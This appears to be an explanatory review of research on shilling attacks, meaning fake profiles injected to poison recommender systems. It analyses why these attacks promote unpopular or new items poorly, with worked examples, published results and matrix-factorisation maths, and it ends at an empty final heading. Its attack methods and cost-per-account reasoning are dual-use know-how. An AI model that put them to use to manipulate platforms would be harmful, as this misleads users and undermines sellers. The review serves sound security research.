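# Why fake profiles struggle to promote new items, and to reach new users, in recommender systems

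## What are injected profiles, and what counts as a new item or user?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, such as films, books, products or places to visit. Most rely on records of what users did before. This is usually called collaborative filtering, because one person's recommendations depend on what other people chose. Anyone who can open accounts can therefore influence what strangers see. Researchers call a fake account built for this purpose an injected profile, or a shilling profile. Injecting profiles is a form of data poisoning, which means changing a model's training data to change its behaviour.

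People with something new to sell have an obvious motive to inject fake profiles. Lam and Riedl (2004) note in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting newly released films with quotes from critics who did not exist. But many experimenters report that fake profiles work poorly when the item has few real interactions, a weakness called the cold-start limitation.

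### Three kinds of recommender

The table below shows a bookshop with five real customers, six books and two fake accounts. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a blank means no rating. The table is modelled on the worked examples in Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, and Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*.

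| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 1 | | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 2 | | 2 | |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Dan | 2 | | 4 | 5 | | |
| Erin | 4 | 4 | | | | |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | | 5 | |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | | 5 | |

Suppose the shop wants to predict Alice's rating of book E. User-to-user filtering looks for customers whose rows resemble hers. Ben is the only real customer who has rated E, and like Alice he rated A and B high and C low. He gave E a 2, so the simplest version of the method, which uses the closest neighbour's rating, predicts a 2 for Alice. The two fake rows match hers exactly on A, B and C, which makes them closer neighbours than Ben, so adding them changes the prediction to 5. Working systems average over more neighbours and weight each one by similarity. Lam and Riedl used 20 neighbours, as did Mobasher's group. An equal average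 of Ben and the two fakes would give 4.

Item-to-item filtering compares columns instead, then predicts from the user's ratings of similar items. Ben rated E and C below his average and A and B above it, so his ratings make E similar to C. Alice gave C a 1, so the prediction for E is 1. The fakes rate E as highly as A and rate C lowest. With both fakes in the data, E's column resembles A's, and the prediction is based on Alice's 5 for A. One fake would not be enough under the standard similarity formula, because Ben's row still counts. Burke and colleagues note that an attacker can write a whole row but can only add entries to a column that other people have already partly filled.

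Matrix factorisation learns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, for every user and every item, instead of comparing rows or columns directly. It predicts a rating by multiplying the user's vector and the item's vector number by number, then adding the results. Suppose Alice's vector is (2, 0), Carla's is (0.4, 2.4), book A's is (2.5, 0) and book C's is (0.5, 2). Alice's predicted ratings are then 5 for A and 1 for C, and Carla's are 1 and 5, as in the table. Training starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them until the predictions come close to the recorded ratings. The fakes' 5s for E are two more ratings to fit, and fitting them pulls E's vector towards values that produce high predicted ratings for people who like A and B. Real vectors are longer. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) used 128 numbers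 for each user and item. Most of the recommenders that researchers now attack, including those that treat users and items as points in a network, use latent vectors of some kind.

### Ratings and clicks

Star ratings are explicit feedback. Platforms collect far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and visits, which the table records as 1s and 0s. A 1 means that an interaction happened, but a 0 is ambiguous. Alice may have looked at book D and disliked it, or she may never have heard of it. Similarly, Burke and colleagues note that a visitor who spends less time on one web page than on another did not necessarily dislike the first page.

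Tang and colleagues define a 0 as "unknown", but their model still has to do something with it. For matrix factorisation, training minimises

Σ w (x − p·q)² + λ (Σ‖p‖² + Σ‖q‖²)

Here x is the recorded 1 or 0, p and q are the latent vectors of the user and the item, and λ sets the penalty on large vectors. The weight w sets how much each entry matters. In a small test on synthetic data, w was 20 for a click and 1 for a blank, so each blank counted as weak evidence of no interest. Because a typical table is nearly all blanks, their combined weight can still be large.

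Researchers often convert ratings into clicks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings, counting a rating of 5 as a 1 and everything else as a 0. The same rule would erase Ben's 2 for book E in the bookshop, leaving E with no real interactions, like book F.

### Inside a fake profile

The target item, here book E, is the one the attacker wants recommended more often. The fake profile gives it the top rating, or a click. The other items in the profile (A, B and C) are filler items, meant to make the account resemble real users. Some researchers split this group. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems (2025)* uses "selected items" for those the attacker picks on purpose, such as bestsellers, and "filler" for the rest, which may vary from one fake to the next. The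 fake profile leaves all items outside these groups blank.

Attackers can fill these slots in many ways. In Lam and Riedl's simpler attack, each fake rated the non-target films at random around the overall average. Their stronger attack used each film's own average, which made the fakes more like real users. In both attacks, every fake rated all 3,404 films in the data, which no real person does. Lam and Riedl chose this because the recommenders they tested give less weight to similarities based on few shared ratings. Xie and colleagues instead limited each fake to the average number of films in a real profile, which was 38 on MovieLens-1M.

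Lam and Riedl call promoting an item a "push" attack and demoting one a "nuke" attack. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, treat attacks meant to spoil the recommendations in general as a separate category. Most recent work studies promotion, partly because an attacker can demote one item by promoting others, as *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems (2025)* points out. Demotion also makes little sense for a new item, because hardly anyone is being shown it yet. Accordingly, the target in the demotion experiments in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data (2024)* was the best-rated item among those with at least 50 ratings.

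The attack budget is the number of fake profiles, usually set as a percentage of real users, and 1% is a common choice. Tang and colleagues used 131 fakes with about 13,100 users of Gowalla, a service for recording places visited, and Xie and colleagues used 60 on MovieLens-1M. Lam and Riedl used 25 to 100 fakes among 7,463 users, or 0.3% to 1.3%. The bookshop has two fakes to five customers, or 40%, which is why its predictions change so much. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* instead sets the number of fakes at 10% to 20% of the ratings the target already has. Under that rule, an attacker could add no fakes for a book nobody has rated.

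When the number of fake profiles is tied to the number of users, an unpopular item can receive far more fake clicks than real ones. If all 131 fakes on Gowalla clicked on a venue with 15 real visitors, they would outnumber those visitors almost nine to one. Unpopular items would therefore seem easy to promote.

The attacker seldom knows which recommender the platform runs, so researchers usually assume that the attacker can collect the data, since ratings and reviews are often public, but cannot see the model. The attacker therefore trains a stand-in, called the surrogate model, on the collected data plus a first draft of the fake profiles. The attacker checks how highly the surrogate ranks the target item for real users, adjusts the fakes to improve that ranking, retrains the surrogate, and repeats. The attacker then adds the finished profiles to the real system's data, and the recommender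 trained on that data is called the victim model. Success on the surrogate may not carry over to the victim. When Xie and colleagues ran an existing attack of this type on MovieLens-1M, it raised the targets' exposure by 32% on a victim of the same design as the surrogate, and by 16% to 22% on three other designs. A weak result on a victim model can therefore come from a poor surrogate rather than from the item itself.

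### Measuring success

Prediction shift is the change in an item's predicted rating, averaged over users. For Alice and book E under simple user-to-user filtering, it is 5 − 2 = 3. It doesn't measure whether the item reaches the top of the recommendation list, which is the only part people look at. On MovieLens, the median user who browsed recommendations stopped within the first 40 films. If a film's predicted rating rises from 2 to 3, users still won't see it, while the same one-point rise from 4 to 5 may put it on the first page.

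The hit ratio (HR@K) is the share of real users whose top K recommendations include the target item. Tang's and Xie's groups each promote five items together and count a hit if any one of them appears, so their figures run higher than they would for a single item. *IndirectAD (2025)* counts hits only within a group of users that the attacker wants to reach.

Prediction shift and list-based measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Lam and Riedl counted how many of their 22 target films appeared, on average, in a user's top 40. Against item-to-item filtering, 100 of the cruder fake profiles moved predicted ratings by 0.07 of a point and raised that count by 229%. The same number of better-informed fakes moved ratings by 0.47 of a point but raised the count by 117%.

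The 229% is a relative gain. The average rose from 0.24 target films per list to about 0.8, or roughly half a film per user, and Lam and Riedl doubted that an attacker would find that worth the trouble. When items start near zero, relative and absolute gains can lead to opposite conclusions. An item that goes from one user in 10,000 to one in 100 has grown a hundredfold. An item that goes from 10% of users to 14% has grown by only 40% but gained about four times as many viewers. If no user sees the item before the attack, the relative gain is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

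### What "cold" and "new" mean

Cold start is the difficulty of making recommendations for an item or user with little or no recorded history. In the literature on fake profiles, "cold" covers at least three situations, and the bookshop has an example of each. Book F is strictly new, meaning no real customer has interacted with it. Book E has one real rating and represents items with a handful of interactions. Book D is a tail item, which means only that it is in the less popular half of the catalogue. In a real catalogue, a tail item may have dozens of interactions, enough for a recommender to model it reasonably well.

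Tang and colleagues use "cold" in two of these senses within one paper. While preparing the Gowalla data, they removed "cold-start" users and items, meaning those with fewer than 15 interactions. They later report results for "cold items", meaning the remaining venues with fewer clicks than the median. Xie and colleagues class the bottom 80% of items as unpopular. They also removed items with fewer than 15 interactions from Gowalla and those with fewer than 10 from a collection of Amazon book data. However, they compared popular with unpopular targets on MovieLens-1M, for which they report no such cut. Lam and Riedl's 22 films are unusual in including one with no ratings and two with fewer than ten.

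Users and fake accounts can be new, as well as target items. A new user has no ratings for a fake profile to resemble, and many systems show such users whatever is popular. Little can be learned about new users from experiments on filtered data, because every user in the data has a history. On a real platform, a fake account also starts out new and has to build up ratings before it can pass for an established user. Mobasher and colleagues note that sites may limit how fast anyone can do this. Fake accounts don't face this problem in most experiments, because they start with complete histories and the victim model is trained on them from scratch.

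If the attacker moves the two fake 5s from book E to book F, which no real customer has rated, the fakes don't have to outweigh a low rating like Ben's. Lam and Riedl did find new items easier to promote, but Tang's and Xie's groups found unpopular items harder to promote. It is therefore unclear whether fake profiles really fail on new items and, if they do, why.

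## How much weaker are fake profiles when the target item is unpopular?

Tang and colleagues described the cold-start limitation early, in 2020. Their main experiments promoted popular venues on Gowalla. They then took the attack that had transferred best to other recommenders, tested it on venues of different popularity, and concluded that cold items are "much harder to get promoted". Xie and colleagues reached the same conclusion in April 2026 using film ratings and newer attacks. In both papers, unpopular items end up in far fewer recommendation lists than popular ones, but usually gain more in relative terms. The evidence in a third paper, which Xie and colleagues cite in support, mostly goes against their conclusion.

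### Venues on Gowalla

Tang's attacker uses matrix factorisation as the surrogate model and looks for the fake clicks that minimise

−Σᵤ log( exp(rᵤₖ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵤᵢ) )

Here rᵤₖ is the surrogate's score for real user u and target item k. The outer sum covers every real user and the inner sum every item, so the value falls when the target's score rises relative to other items' scores. A fake click affects these scores only indirectly, by changing the vectors that the surrogate learns. Tang and colleagues traced this effect back through the last 10% of training steps. Earlier attackers had left this indirect effect out of their calculations, which made their attacks weaker.

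The researchers used 131 fake profiles to promote sets of five venues from four popularity bands. Ranked by number of clicks, head venues were the top 5%, the upper torso the next 20%, the lower torso the next 25%, and the tail the bottom half.

They trained six victim models on the poisoned data. One used the same kind of matrix factorisation as the surrogate, and another used item-to-item filtering. A third, neural collaborative filtering (NCF), passes the user's and item's vectors through a neural network. Two were autoencoders, networks that compress a record and then reconstruct it, one for items' records and one for users'. The last, metric learning, places users and items as points in a space and recommends the items nearest to each user.

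On matrix factorisation, HR@50 rose from 0.1014 to 0.1405 for head venues and from 0.0005 to 0.0183 for tail venues. Among 13,100 users, that is from about 1,330 users to 1,840 for the head, and from about 7 to 240 for the tail. The same number of fakes therefore reached about 510 more users for head venues and about 230 more for tail venues. The table gives the increase in HR@50 for every victim and band.

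| Victim model | Head | Upper torso | Lower torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0391 | 0.0245 | 0.0217 | 0.0178 |
| Item autoencoder | 0.0225 | 0.0086 | 0.0147 | 0.0134 |
| NCF | 0.0077 | 0.0290 | 0.0158 | 0.0157 |
| User autoencoder | 0.0725 | 0.0146 | 0.0030 | 0.0089 |
| Metric learning | 0.0436 | 0.0231 | 0.0151 | 0.0155 |
| Item-to-item filtering | 0.1056 | 0.0589 | 0.0060 | 0.0125 |
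| Average | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

After the attack, head venues still had the highest hit ratio on all six victims, and tail venues had the lowest. The increases in hit ratio were less regular. On average, they halved from the head to the upper torso and again from there to the lower torso, but were no smaller in the tail. Measured by users gained, venues in the bottom half of the catalogue were no harder to promote than venues just above the median.

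On five of the six victim models, the tail's increase was between 12% and 60% of the head's. On the sixth, NCF, the tail's increase (0.0157) was about twice the head's (0.0077). This single reversal is weak evidence against the pattern, because the head figure looks unusually low next to the 0.0290 gained by upper-torso venues on the same model, and Tang and colleagues give no measure of spread for these results.

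For comparison, a recommender that picked 50 of the 14,000 venues at random would show at least one of five targets to about 1.8% of users. Tail venues reached between 0.05% and 0.7% of users before the attack, depending on the recommender, and between 1.1% and 1.9% afterwards. The fake profiles roughly cancelled the tail venues' initial disadvantage but didn't make them prominent.

Tang and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for the difference, which is that cold items may lie farther from users in latent space.

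### Films on MovieLens

Xie and colleagues mainly wanted fake profiles to work on recommenders other than the surrogate. In each round of the attack, their method, SharpAP, shifts the trained surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack. It then adjusts the fake profiles to succeed against this shifted version.

SharpAP is an add-on for existing attacks, and Xie and colleagues applied it to five. One, which they call RevAdv, is Tang's attack. The other four (RAPU, DADA, CLeaR and DDSP) also optimise fake profiles against a surrogate but use different objectives. To compare targets by popularity, they ran all five attacks on MovieLens-1M, with and without SharpAP, using 60 fake profiles among 6,014 real users. They drew popular targets from the top 20% of films and unpopular targets from the bottom 80%. The four victim recommenders were matrix factorisation,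 BPR (a version of matrix factorisation that learns to rank clicked items above unclicked ones), and LightGCN and SGL, which both treat users and items as points in a network.

On matrix factorisation, RevAdv raised HR@20 from 0.0871 to 0.1107 for popular films, or about 140 more users, and from 0.0026 to 0.0049 for unpopular ones, or about 14 more. SharpAP raised it further, to 0.1224 for popular films, adding about 70 users, and to 0.0053 for unpopular ones, adding about two.

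Across all attacks and victims, the smallest increase for popular films (0.0084) is larger than the largest increase for unpopular films (0.0050). No set of unpopular films reached 1% of users, whereas a recommender that chose 20 of the 3,232 films at random would show one of five targets to about 3%. So these attacks left unpopular films much further below chance than Tang's attacks left tail venues.

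A poor surrogate cannot explain all of this, because unpopular films barely moved even when matrix factorisation was both the surrogate and the victim. SharpAP, which is designed to reduce the mismatch between surrogate and victim, also helped unpopular films only slightly.

Xie and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. They report standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.007 for randomly chosen targets on the same data and victim models, but none for the results split by popularity. The gap between popular and unpopular films is far too large and consistent to be noise, but the extra 0.0004 that SharpAP adds for unpopular films on matrix factorisation could easily be noise.

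The size of the gap probably also depends on the data. Fakes outnumbered the average venue's real clicks on Gowalla, 131 to 31, but on MovieLens-1M there were 60 fakes and an average of 70 real interactions per film. Tang's group also counted hits in the top 50, while Xie's counted them in the top 20. Even on Gowalla, Xie's version of Tang's attack raised HR@20 for randomly chosen venues only slightly, from 0.0119 to 0.0135. Xie's group limited each fake there to 33 clicks, the average for real users.

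### An earlier paper with mostly opposite results

Xie and colleagues cite Tang's paper and *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that unpopular items are harder to promote, but most of the results in the second paper do not show this.

Lin and colleagues build each fake profile from part of a real user's profile and give the target item the top rating. A neural network fills in ratings for a few chosen items, such as popular films of the same genre as the target. It is trained to produce profiles that a second network, trained to detect fakes, cannot distinguish from real ones.

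They added 50 fake profiles to each of three small sets of ratings. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, FilmTrust has 780, and Automotive, a set of Amazon ratings of automotive products, has 2,928. In each, they promoted five randomly chosen items and, separately, five long-tail items. The long-tail items had at most one rating on MovieLens, two on FilmTrust and three on Automotive, so they were much closer to new than any item in Tang's data.

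The table shows HR@10 across all users after the attack, with the random targets first and the long-tail targets second.

| Victim model | MovieLens-100K | FilmTrust | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.185 / 0.506 | 0.282 / 0.196 | 0.054 / 0.009 |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 0.170 / 0.342 | 0.361 / 0.380 | 0.025 / 0.021 |
| User autoencoder | 0.201 / 0.489 | 0.355 / 0.515 | 0.005 / 0.000 |
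| Item autoencoder | 0.099 / 0.237 | 0.833 / 0.840 | 0.897 / 0.862 |

On MovieLens, fake profiles promoted films with at most one rating more successfully than better-known films against all four victim recommenders, and with matrix factorisation those films reached half of all users. On FilmTrust, long-tail films did better on three of the four recommenders. Better-known items did consistently better only on Automotive.

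The MovieLens result doesn't depend on Lin's own way of building fakes. For comparison, Lin and colleagues ran two much simpler attacks, of the kind Lam and Riedl used, against four victims. Long-tail films on MovieLens had the higher hit ratio in seven of the eight cases.

Lin and colleagues report only post-attack hit ratios, so readers cannot calculate how much each group's ratio rose. They do report that, on MovieLens with matrix factorisation, the average predicted rating rose by 1.75 points for random targets and by 2.89 for long-tail targets. The long-tail films also had higher hit ratios after the attack.

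Several differences from the other two papers could account for this. The recommenders Lin attacked predict star ratings, and a film with one real rating and fifty fake 5s has an almost perfect average. The recommenders Tang and Xie attacked learn from clicks, and some of them treat every missing click as weak evidence that the user isn't interested. Lin's budget of fake profiles on MovieLens was also about 5% of users instead of 1%, and the catalogue was smaller. Because all of these differed at once, the comparison cannot show which one mattered. It does show that in some recommenders rare items are no harder to promote, and that the claim for which Xie cites Lin's paper holds only for the Automotive data.

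Wang and colleagues also give this limitation little attention in their January 2024 survey of 45 papers. Their list of open problems includes new kinds of recommender, more varied motives, missing theory, long-term effects and ways of neutralising poisoned data, but not the weakness of attacks on unpopular items. They cite Tang's paper only as an example of an attack for people without full access to the data.

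Largely the same team published a second survey in June, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It groups the practical constraints on an attacker under knowledge, cost and invisibility, and places Tang's paper under knowledge. It does not list the target's popularity as a constraint, although it describes an attack designed around the idea that some users are harder to influence than others.

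### Adding items to real users' histories

*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also compares targets by popularity, but its attacker adds items to the histories of real users, for example through malware on their devices, instead of creating fake accounts. This attacker is much more powerful than one who can only open accounts, because they can alter every user's history and know exactly which model the platform runs. The results are therefore evidence about popularity, but not about injected profiles.

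The attack targets sequential recommenders, which use the order of a person's past choices to predict the next one. Du's method, INFAttack, estimates how much adding each possible item to a user's history would change the target item's chances of being recommended, without retraining the model. It then adds the item with the largest estimated effect. Du and colleagues added two items per user in the MovieLens-1M dataset, and one per user in the Steam games and Amazon Beauty datasets.

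The experiments used four recommenders and five datasets, with five target items each from the most popular 20%, the least popular 20% and the middle. The measure of success was NDCG@10, which rises as the target moves up the top ten, from 0 if it never appears there to 1 if it always comes first.

The paper also tests three existing methods for comparison, and reports that they sometimes backfired on the least popular items. Its results give little support for this. Across the 60 combinations of method, recommender and dataset, the score for the least popular items fell in five, each time by 0.001, the smallest change that three decimal places can show. The largest fall anywhere in the comparison was 0.003, for items in the middle group.

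INFAttack raised scores much more for the most popular 20% of items than for the least popular 20%, although Du and colleagues describe it as stable for both popular and unpopular items. For the least popular items, the score stayed the same in six of 20 cases and rose by 0.005 or less in 13. The exception was a recommender called SASRec on MovieLens-1M, where the score rose from 0.008 to 0.121. For the most popular items on the Beauty dataset, SASRec's score rose from 0.246 to 0.998, so the targets came first for almost every user.

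Popular items also gained more in relative terms in most of these tests. With a recommender called NARM on MovieLens-1M, the score roughly tripled for popular items, from 0.202 to 0.639, but rose by only 60% for the least popular, from 0.005 to 0.008. In this setting, even an attacker who could edit every real user's history gained almost nothing for the least popular items.

### How close to new were the items?

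None of these four groups reports results for strictly new items, and they differ in how close they came.

| Study | Items removed before the experiment | Unpopular targets | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Fewer than 15 interactions | Bottom half | 1% of real users |
| Xie and colleagues | No minimum reported for MovieLens-1M | Bottom 80% | 1% of real users |
| Lin and colleagues | No ratings | At most one, two or three ratings | 50, or 1.7% to 6.4% of real users |
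| Du and colleagues | No minimum stated | Bottom 20% | None |

Tang's group held back 20% of the data for testing, so the least popular venues would typically have had about 12 real clicks in the training data. The experiment compares well-known venues with less well-known ones, so it cannot show how fake profiles would affect a brand-new venue.

The bottom 80% in Xie's comparison covers about 2,590 films. Some may have had only one or two 5-star ratings, and others probably had dozens. Xie and colleagues drew five of these films at a time and reported only the average result. If the films with almost no ratings behaved differently from the rest, the average would not show it.

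Du and colleagues say they prepared their data the same way as an earlier paper but give no threshold, so it is unclear whether their least popular items were close to new.

Lin and colleagues removed only items with no ratings, so their targets included items with a single rating. They also say they removed users with fewer than 15 ratings because such users are "too vulnerable". That rule cannot have applied to all three datasets, because users in the Automotive data average only seven ratings.

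Rare items therefore did better most often in the paper that came closest to testing new items. This doesn't prove that new items are easier to promote than tail items, because Lin's recommenders and budgets differed too. A cleaner test would keep the data, the victim model and the budget the same and vary only the target item's number of real interactions, starting from zero.

### Absolute and relative gains

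When the attack targeted matrix factorisation, Tang's unpopular (tail) venues appeared in about 37 times as many recommendation lists as before, while popular (head) venues appeared in 1.4 times as many. By that measure, unpopular venues were far easier to promote. Tail venues had the larger relative gain on all six recommenders attacked, although their hit ratio rose less than threefold on item-to-item filtering.

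Xie's results split the same way. There were 40 comparisons, covering five attacks, each with and without SharpAP, on four victim models. In all 40, popular films gained more users, but unpopular films had the larger percentage gain. For example, RevAdv on matrix factorisation raised the hit ratio by 27% for popular films and by 88% for unpopular ones. These experiments therefore support the cold-start limitation only if gains are measured in absolute terms.

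Xie and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at one group of users, using the 1,705 women and 4,309 men in MovieLens-1M. The attacker wanted women to see the target films and men not to, so the researchers measured success by subtracting the men's hit ratio from the women's. They report that SharpAP improved RevAdv by 600% for unpopular films on matrix factorisation, compared with 30% for popular films. The 600% is the largest relative gain they highlight, but it is measured from a baseline close to zero.

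For unpopular films, the difference between the groups rose from 0.0014 to 0.0105. If no men saw the films, that would be a rise from about two women to 18. For popular films, the difference rose from 0.0412 to 0.0537, or another 21 women on the same assumption. SharpAP's absolute benefit was therefore slightly larger for popular films, despite the much smaller percentage. The 600% also comes from the victim most favourable to SharpAP. On the other three, SharpAP multiplied the difference for unpopular films by 1.9 to 2.7.

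In the *IndirectAD* experiments, no user saw the target before the attack, so only absolute gains are available. Hit ratios also miss any climb that ends below the cutoff. A venue that rises from 10,000th place to 60th still has an HR@50 of zero. Tang, Xie and Du all used measures of this kind, so their figures don't show whether a failed attack did nothing or fell just short. An attack that fell just short might succeed with a few more fake accounts, but neither Tang's nor Xie's comparison by popularity varied the number of fakes.

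Fake accounts take money or effort to create, so the number of extra users each one reaches matters to an attacker. On Gowalla with matrix factorisation, each fake account put a set of popular venues in the recommendation lists of 3.9 more users, and a set of unpopular venues in the lists of 1.8 more. On MovieLens-1M, each RevAdv fake account put popular films in the lists of 2.4 more users, but it took more than four to put unpopular films in the list of one more user. Only some of the users who see an item in their list will click on it.

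Someone selling a little-known product can't promote a famous one instead, so they have to decide whether the extra viewers are worth the cost of the accounts. Tang's tail result of 230 more users for 131 accounts might justify that cost, but Xie's result of 14 more users for 60 accounts almost certainly would not.

A platform that wants to know how many people an attack has misled also needs the absolute figure, which is usually higher for attacks on popular items. The relative figure is more useful for detection, because a venue that suddenly appears in 37 times as many lists is conspicuous, while a 40% rise in a popular venue's exposure could come from an ordinary increase in demand.

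## Why does a trained model resist promoting an item with few interactions?

When a recommender learns from clicks, fake clicks easily raise the score of an item with few clicks, but that score starts very low. Ten fake clicks can triple it and still leave it far below the scores of items already in users' recommendation lists. This is clearest in matrix factorisation, where a short calculation gives the effect of a fake click on an item's vector.

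### The effect of a fake click

Training normally adjusts user and item vectors together. If the user vectors stay fixed, the only unknown for a given item is its own vector q, and training picks the q that minimises

Σᵤ wᵤ (xᵤ − pᵤ·q)² + λ‖q‖²

The sum covers every user, real and fake. As before, x is 1 for a click and 0 for a blank, w is the weight of that entry, p is the user's vector and λ sets the penalty on long vectors. Setting the derivative to zero gives

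q = (Σᵤ wᵤ pᵤpᵤᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σᵤ wᵤ xᵤ pᵤ

where I is the identity matrix. The sum on the right adds up the vectors of the users who clicked, since x is 0 for everyone else. The sum in the brackets includes every user, and because the formula divides by it, each blank makes the item's vector shorter. Clicks therefore pull the item towards the people who clicked, while the blanks and the penalty hold it back.

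An illustrative example needs only one number per vector. Suppose 1,000 real users have identical tastes, so each has the vector 1, and the fakes imitate them well enough to have the vector 1 too. A click has weight 2 and a blank has weight 1, which Tang and colleagues give as sample values, and λ is 10. An item with n real clicks and m fake clicks then has the score

2(n + m) / (2(n + m) + (1,000 − n) + 10) = 2(n + m) / (1,010 + n + 2m)

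Suppose also that an item needs a score of 0.335 to enter the recommendation list.

| | No real clicks | 5 real clicks | 200 real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0 | 0.010 | 0.331 |
| Score with ten fakes | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.341 |
| Increase | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Fakes needed to reach 0.335 | 255 | 249 | 5 |

Ten fake profiles move the item with 5 clicks nearly twice as far as the item with 200 clicks, but only the item with 200 clicks gets into the recommendation list. That item needs 5 fake profiles to get in, while the item with 5 clicks needs 249.

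Everyone in this example has the same taste, so the popular item enters every user's list at once. Real users differ, so the hit ratio rises gradually. A small push moves a popular item into some users' lists because it is just below the cutoff for many of them, whereas an unpopular item is far below the cutoff for nearly everyone. This fits the results on Gowalla and MovieLens-1M, where unpopular targets had larger percentage gains but popular targets gained more users.

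It also explains why fake clicks can outnumber an item's real clicks and still have little effect. In the example, the cold item has twice as many fake clicks as real ones, but its score is still less than a tenth of what it needs. How the fake clicks compare with the clicks on items already in the list matters more.

The example simplifies in two ways. First, it keeps the cutoff fixed, although fake accounts leave most competing items blank, which lowers those items' scores. If no fake account clicked a competing item that had 204 real clicks, the cold item would overtake it with 200 fake accounts instead of about 250.

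Second, it keeps the user vectors fixed. The calculation is therefore a guide to why cold items lag, and it cannot predict hit ratios.

### Blanks, the penalty and the cutoff

Without the penalty on long vectors, the cold item in the example needs 246 fakes instead of 249. The penalty adds 10 to the denominator of the score, while the item's 995 blanks add 995, so its vector stays short almost entirely because of the blanks.

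Giving clicks more weight relative to blanks doesn't help the cold item catch up. With a weight of 20 instead of 2, ten fakes raise the cold item's score from 0.09 to 0.23, but the popular item already scores 0.83 before the attack. Matching the popular item's pre-attack score takes 244 fakes under either weighting, because the weight multiplies the clicks on both items and cancels out.

The cutoff turns this gap in scores into a gap in recommendations. If the attacker cared only about the change in score, which is what prediction shift measures, the cold item would be the better target. New items can therefore appear easier to promote in an experiment that reports prediction shift, but harder in one that reports hit ratios on the same model.

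A larger catalogue should make the cutoff harder to reach, since more items compete for the same number of places. Xie and colleagues found signs of this in attacks on LightGCN that promoted randomly chosen items. When they raised the number of fake profiles from 1% to 9% of the number of real users, hit ratios rose on both MovieLens-1M and Gowalla, but less on Gowalla, which has about four times as many items. They attribute the difference to catalogue size, though the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the number of interactions per item.

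### Models that ignore blanks

Recommenders trained on star ratings often leave missing ratings out of the calculation. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2024) analyses how fake ratings move an item's vector in such a model. The attacker wants to promote an item to one group of users with similar tastes, and every fake profile in the analysis has the group's average vector u and gives the target item 5 stars.

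Updating only the user vectors, with the item vectors held fixed, did not change the real users' vectors, because each one depends only on that user's own ratings and the vectors of the items rated. The group's average shifted a little as the fake profiles joined it. The attack was much stronger when the user vectors were held fixed and the item's vector was updated instead.

For that second case, their formula simplifies to

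rise in predicted rating = (5 − current predicted rating) × ms / (1 + ms)

Here m is the number of fakes and s = uᵀA⁻¹u, where A is the sum of ppᵀ over the real users who rated the item, plus λI. The value of s is large when few people with the target group's tastes have rated the item. If all n real ratings come from the target group and the penalty λ is small, s is about 1/n. The fakes then close m/(n + m) of the gap between the current prediction and 5 stars.

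With ten fakes, that share is 67% for an item with 5 real ratings and 5% for an item with 200. In the click example, the fakes close 2m/(1,010 + n + 2m) of the gap between the current score and a perfect 1, which is 1.9% for the cold item and 1.6% for the popular one. The fakes therefore close 14 times as much of the gap for the cold item as for the popular one without blanks, but only 1.2 times as much with them.

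Shams and Leith tested the analysis on synthetic users modelled on MovieLens-100K and on Goodreads, a book-rating site. Each dataset had four groups of 250 users, and the attacker added 100 fake profiles to promote an item with an average rating of 3 or less. The fakes also rated filler items that the target group liked more than other groups did, and on which its members mostly agreed. At least 90% of the fakes ended up in the target group.

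On the MovieLens version, the reported vectors imply that the target item's predicted rating rose by about 2.2 points when the item had 5 real ratings from the target group, and by about 0.55 points when it had 250. In a further test on MovieLens-1M, the increase shrank from about 90% to about 30% of the maximum possible as the number of real ratings grew. The simplified formula gives 95% and 29%.

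Real ratings from other groups gave almost no protection. When the target had no ratings from the intended audience and 5 from each of the other three groups (15 in total), its predicted rating rose by about 2.7 points. With 250 from each of the other groups (750 in total), it still rose by about 2.5 points. An item's total number of ratings can therefore be a poor guide to how easily an attacker can promote it to a particular audience.

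The pattern also appeared when Shams and Leith retrained both the user and item vectors in the standard way, instead of keeping the user vectors fixed, and when a neural network combined the vectors to make the prediction.

However, these experiments show that it is easy to raise the predicted rating of an item with few ratings, but not whether the item then reaches the top of a recommendation list. Shams and Leith counted a "hit" whenever the item's predicted rating reached 4, regardless of competing items' ratings. By that standard, the attack succeeded when the item had 5, 50 or 100 real ratings from the target group and failed when it had 175 or 250. They also added fake profiles equal to 10% of the number of real users, ten times the usual proportion.

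The penalty on long vectors matters more in these models, because there are no blanks to outweigh it. Suppose every user's vector is 1 and λ is 10. An item's predicted rating is then the sum of its ratings divided by their number plus 10. A new item with ten fake 5s gets a prediction of only 2.5. Reaching 3.5 takes 24 fake 5s for a new item and 90 for an item with 200 real ratings averaging 3. The penalty lowers the new item's predicted rating, but the new item is still much easier to promote. This may be part of the reason why Lin's group, which attacked models that predict star ratings, found rare films easier to promote on MovieLens-100K.

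### Items with no real clicks

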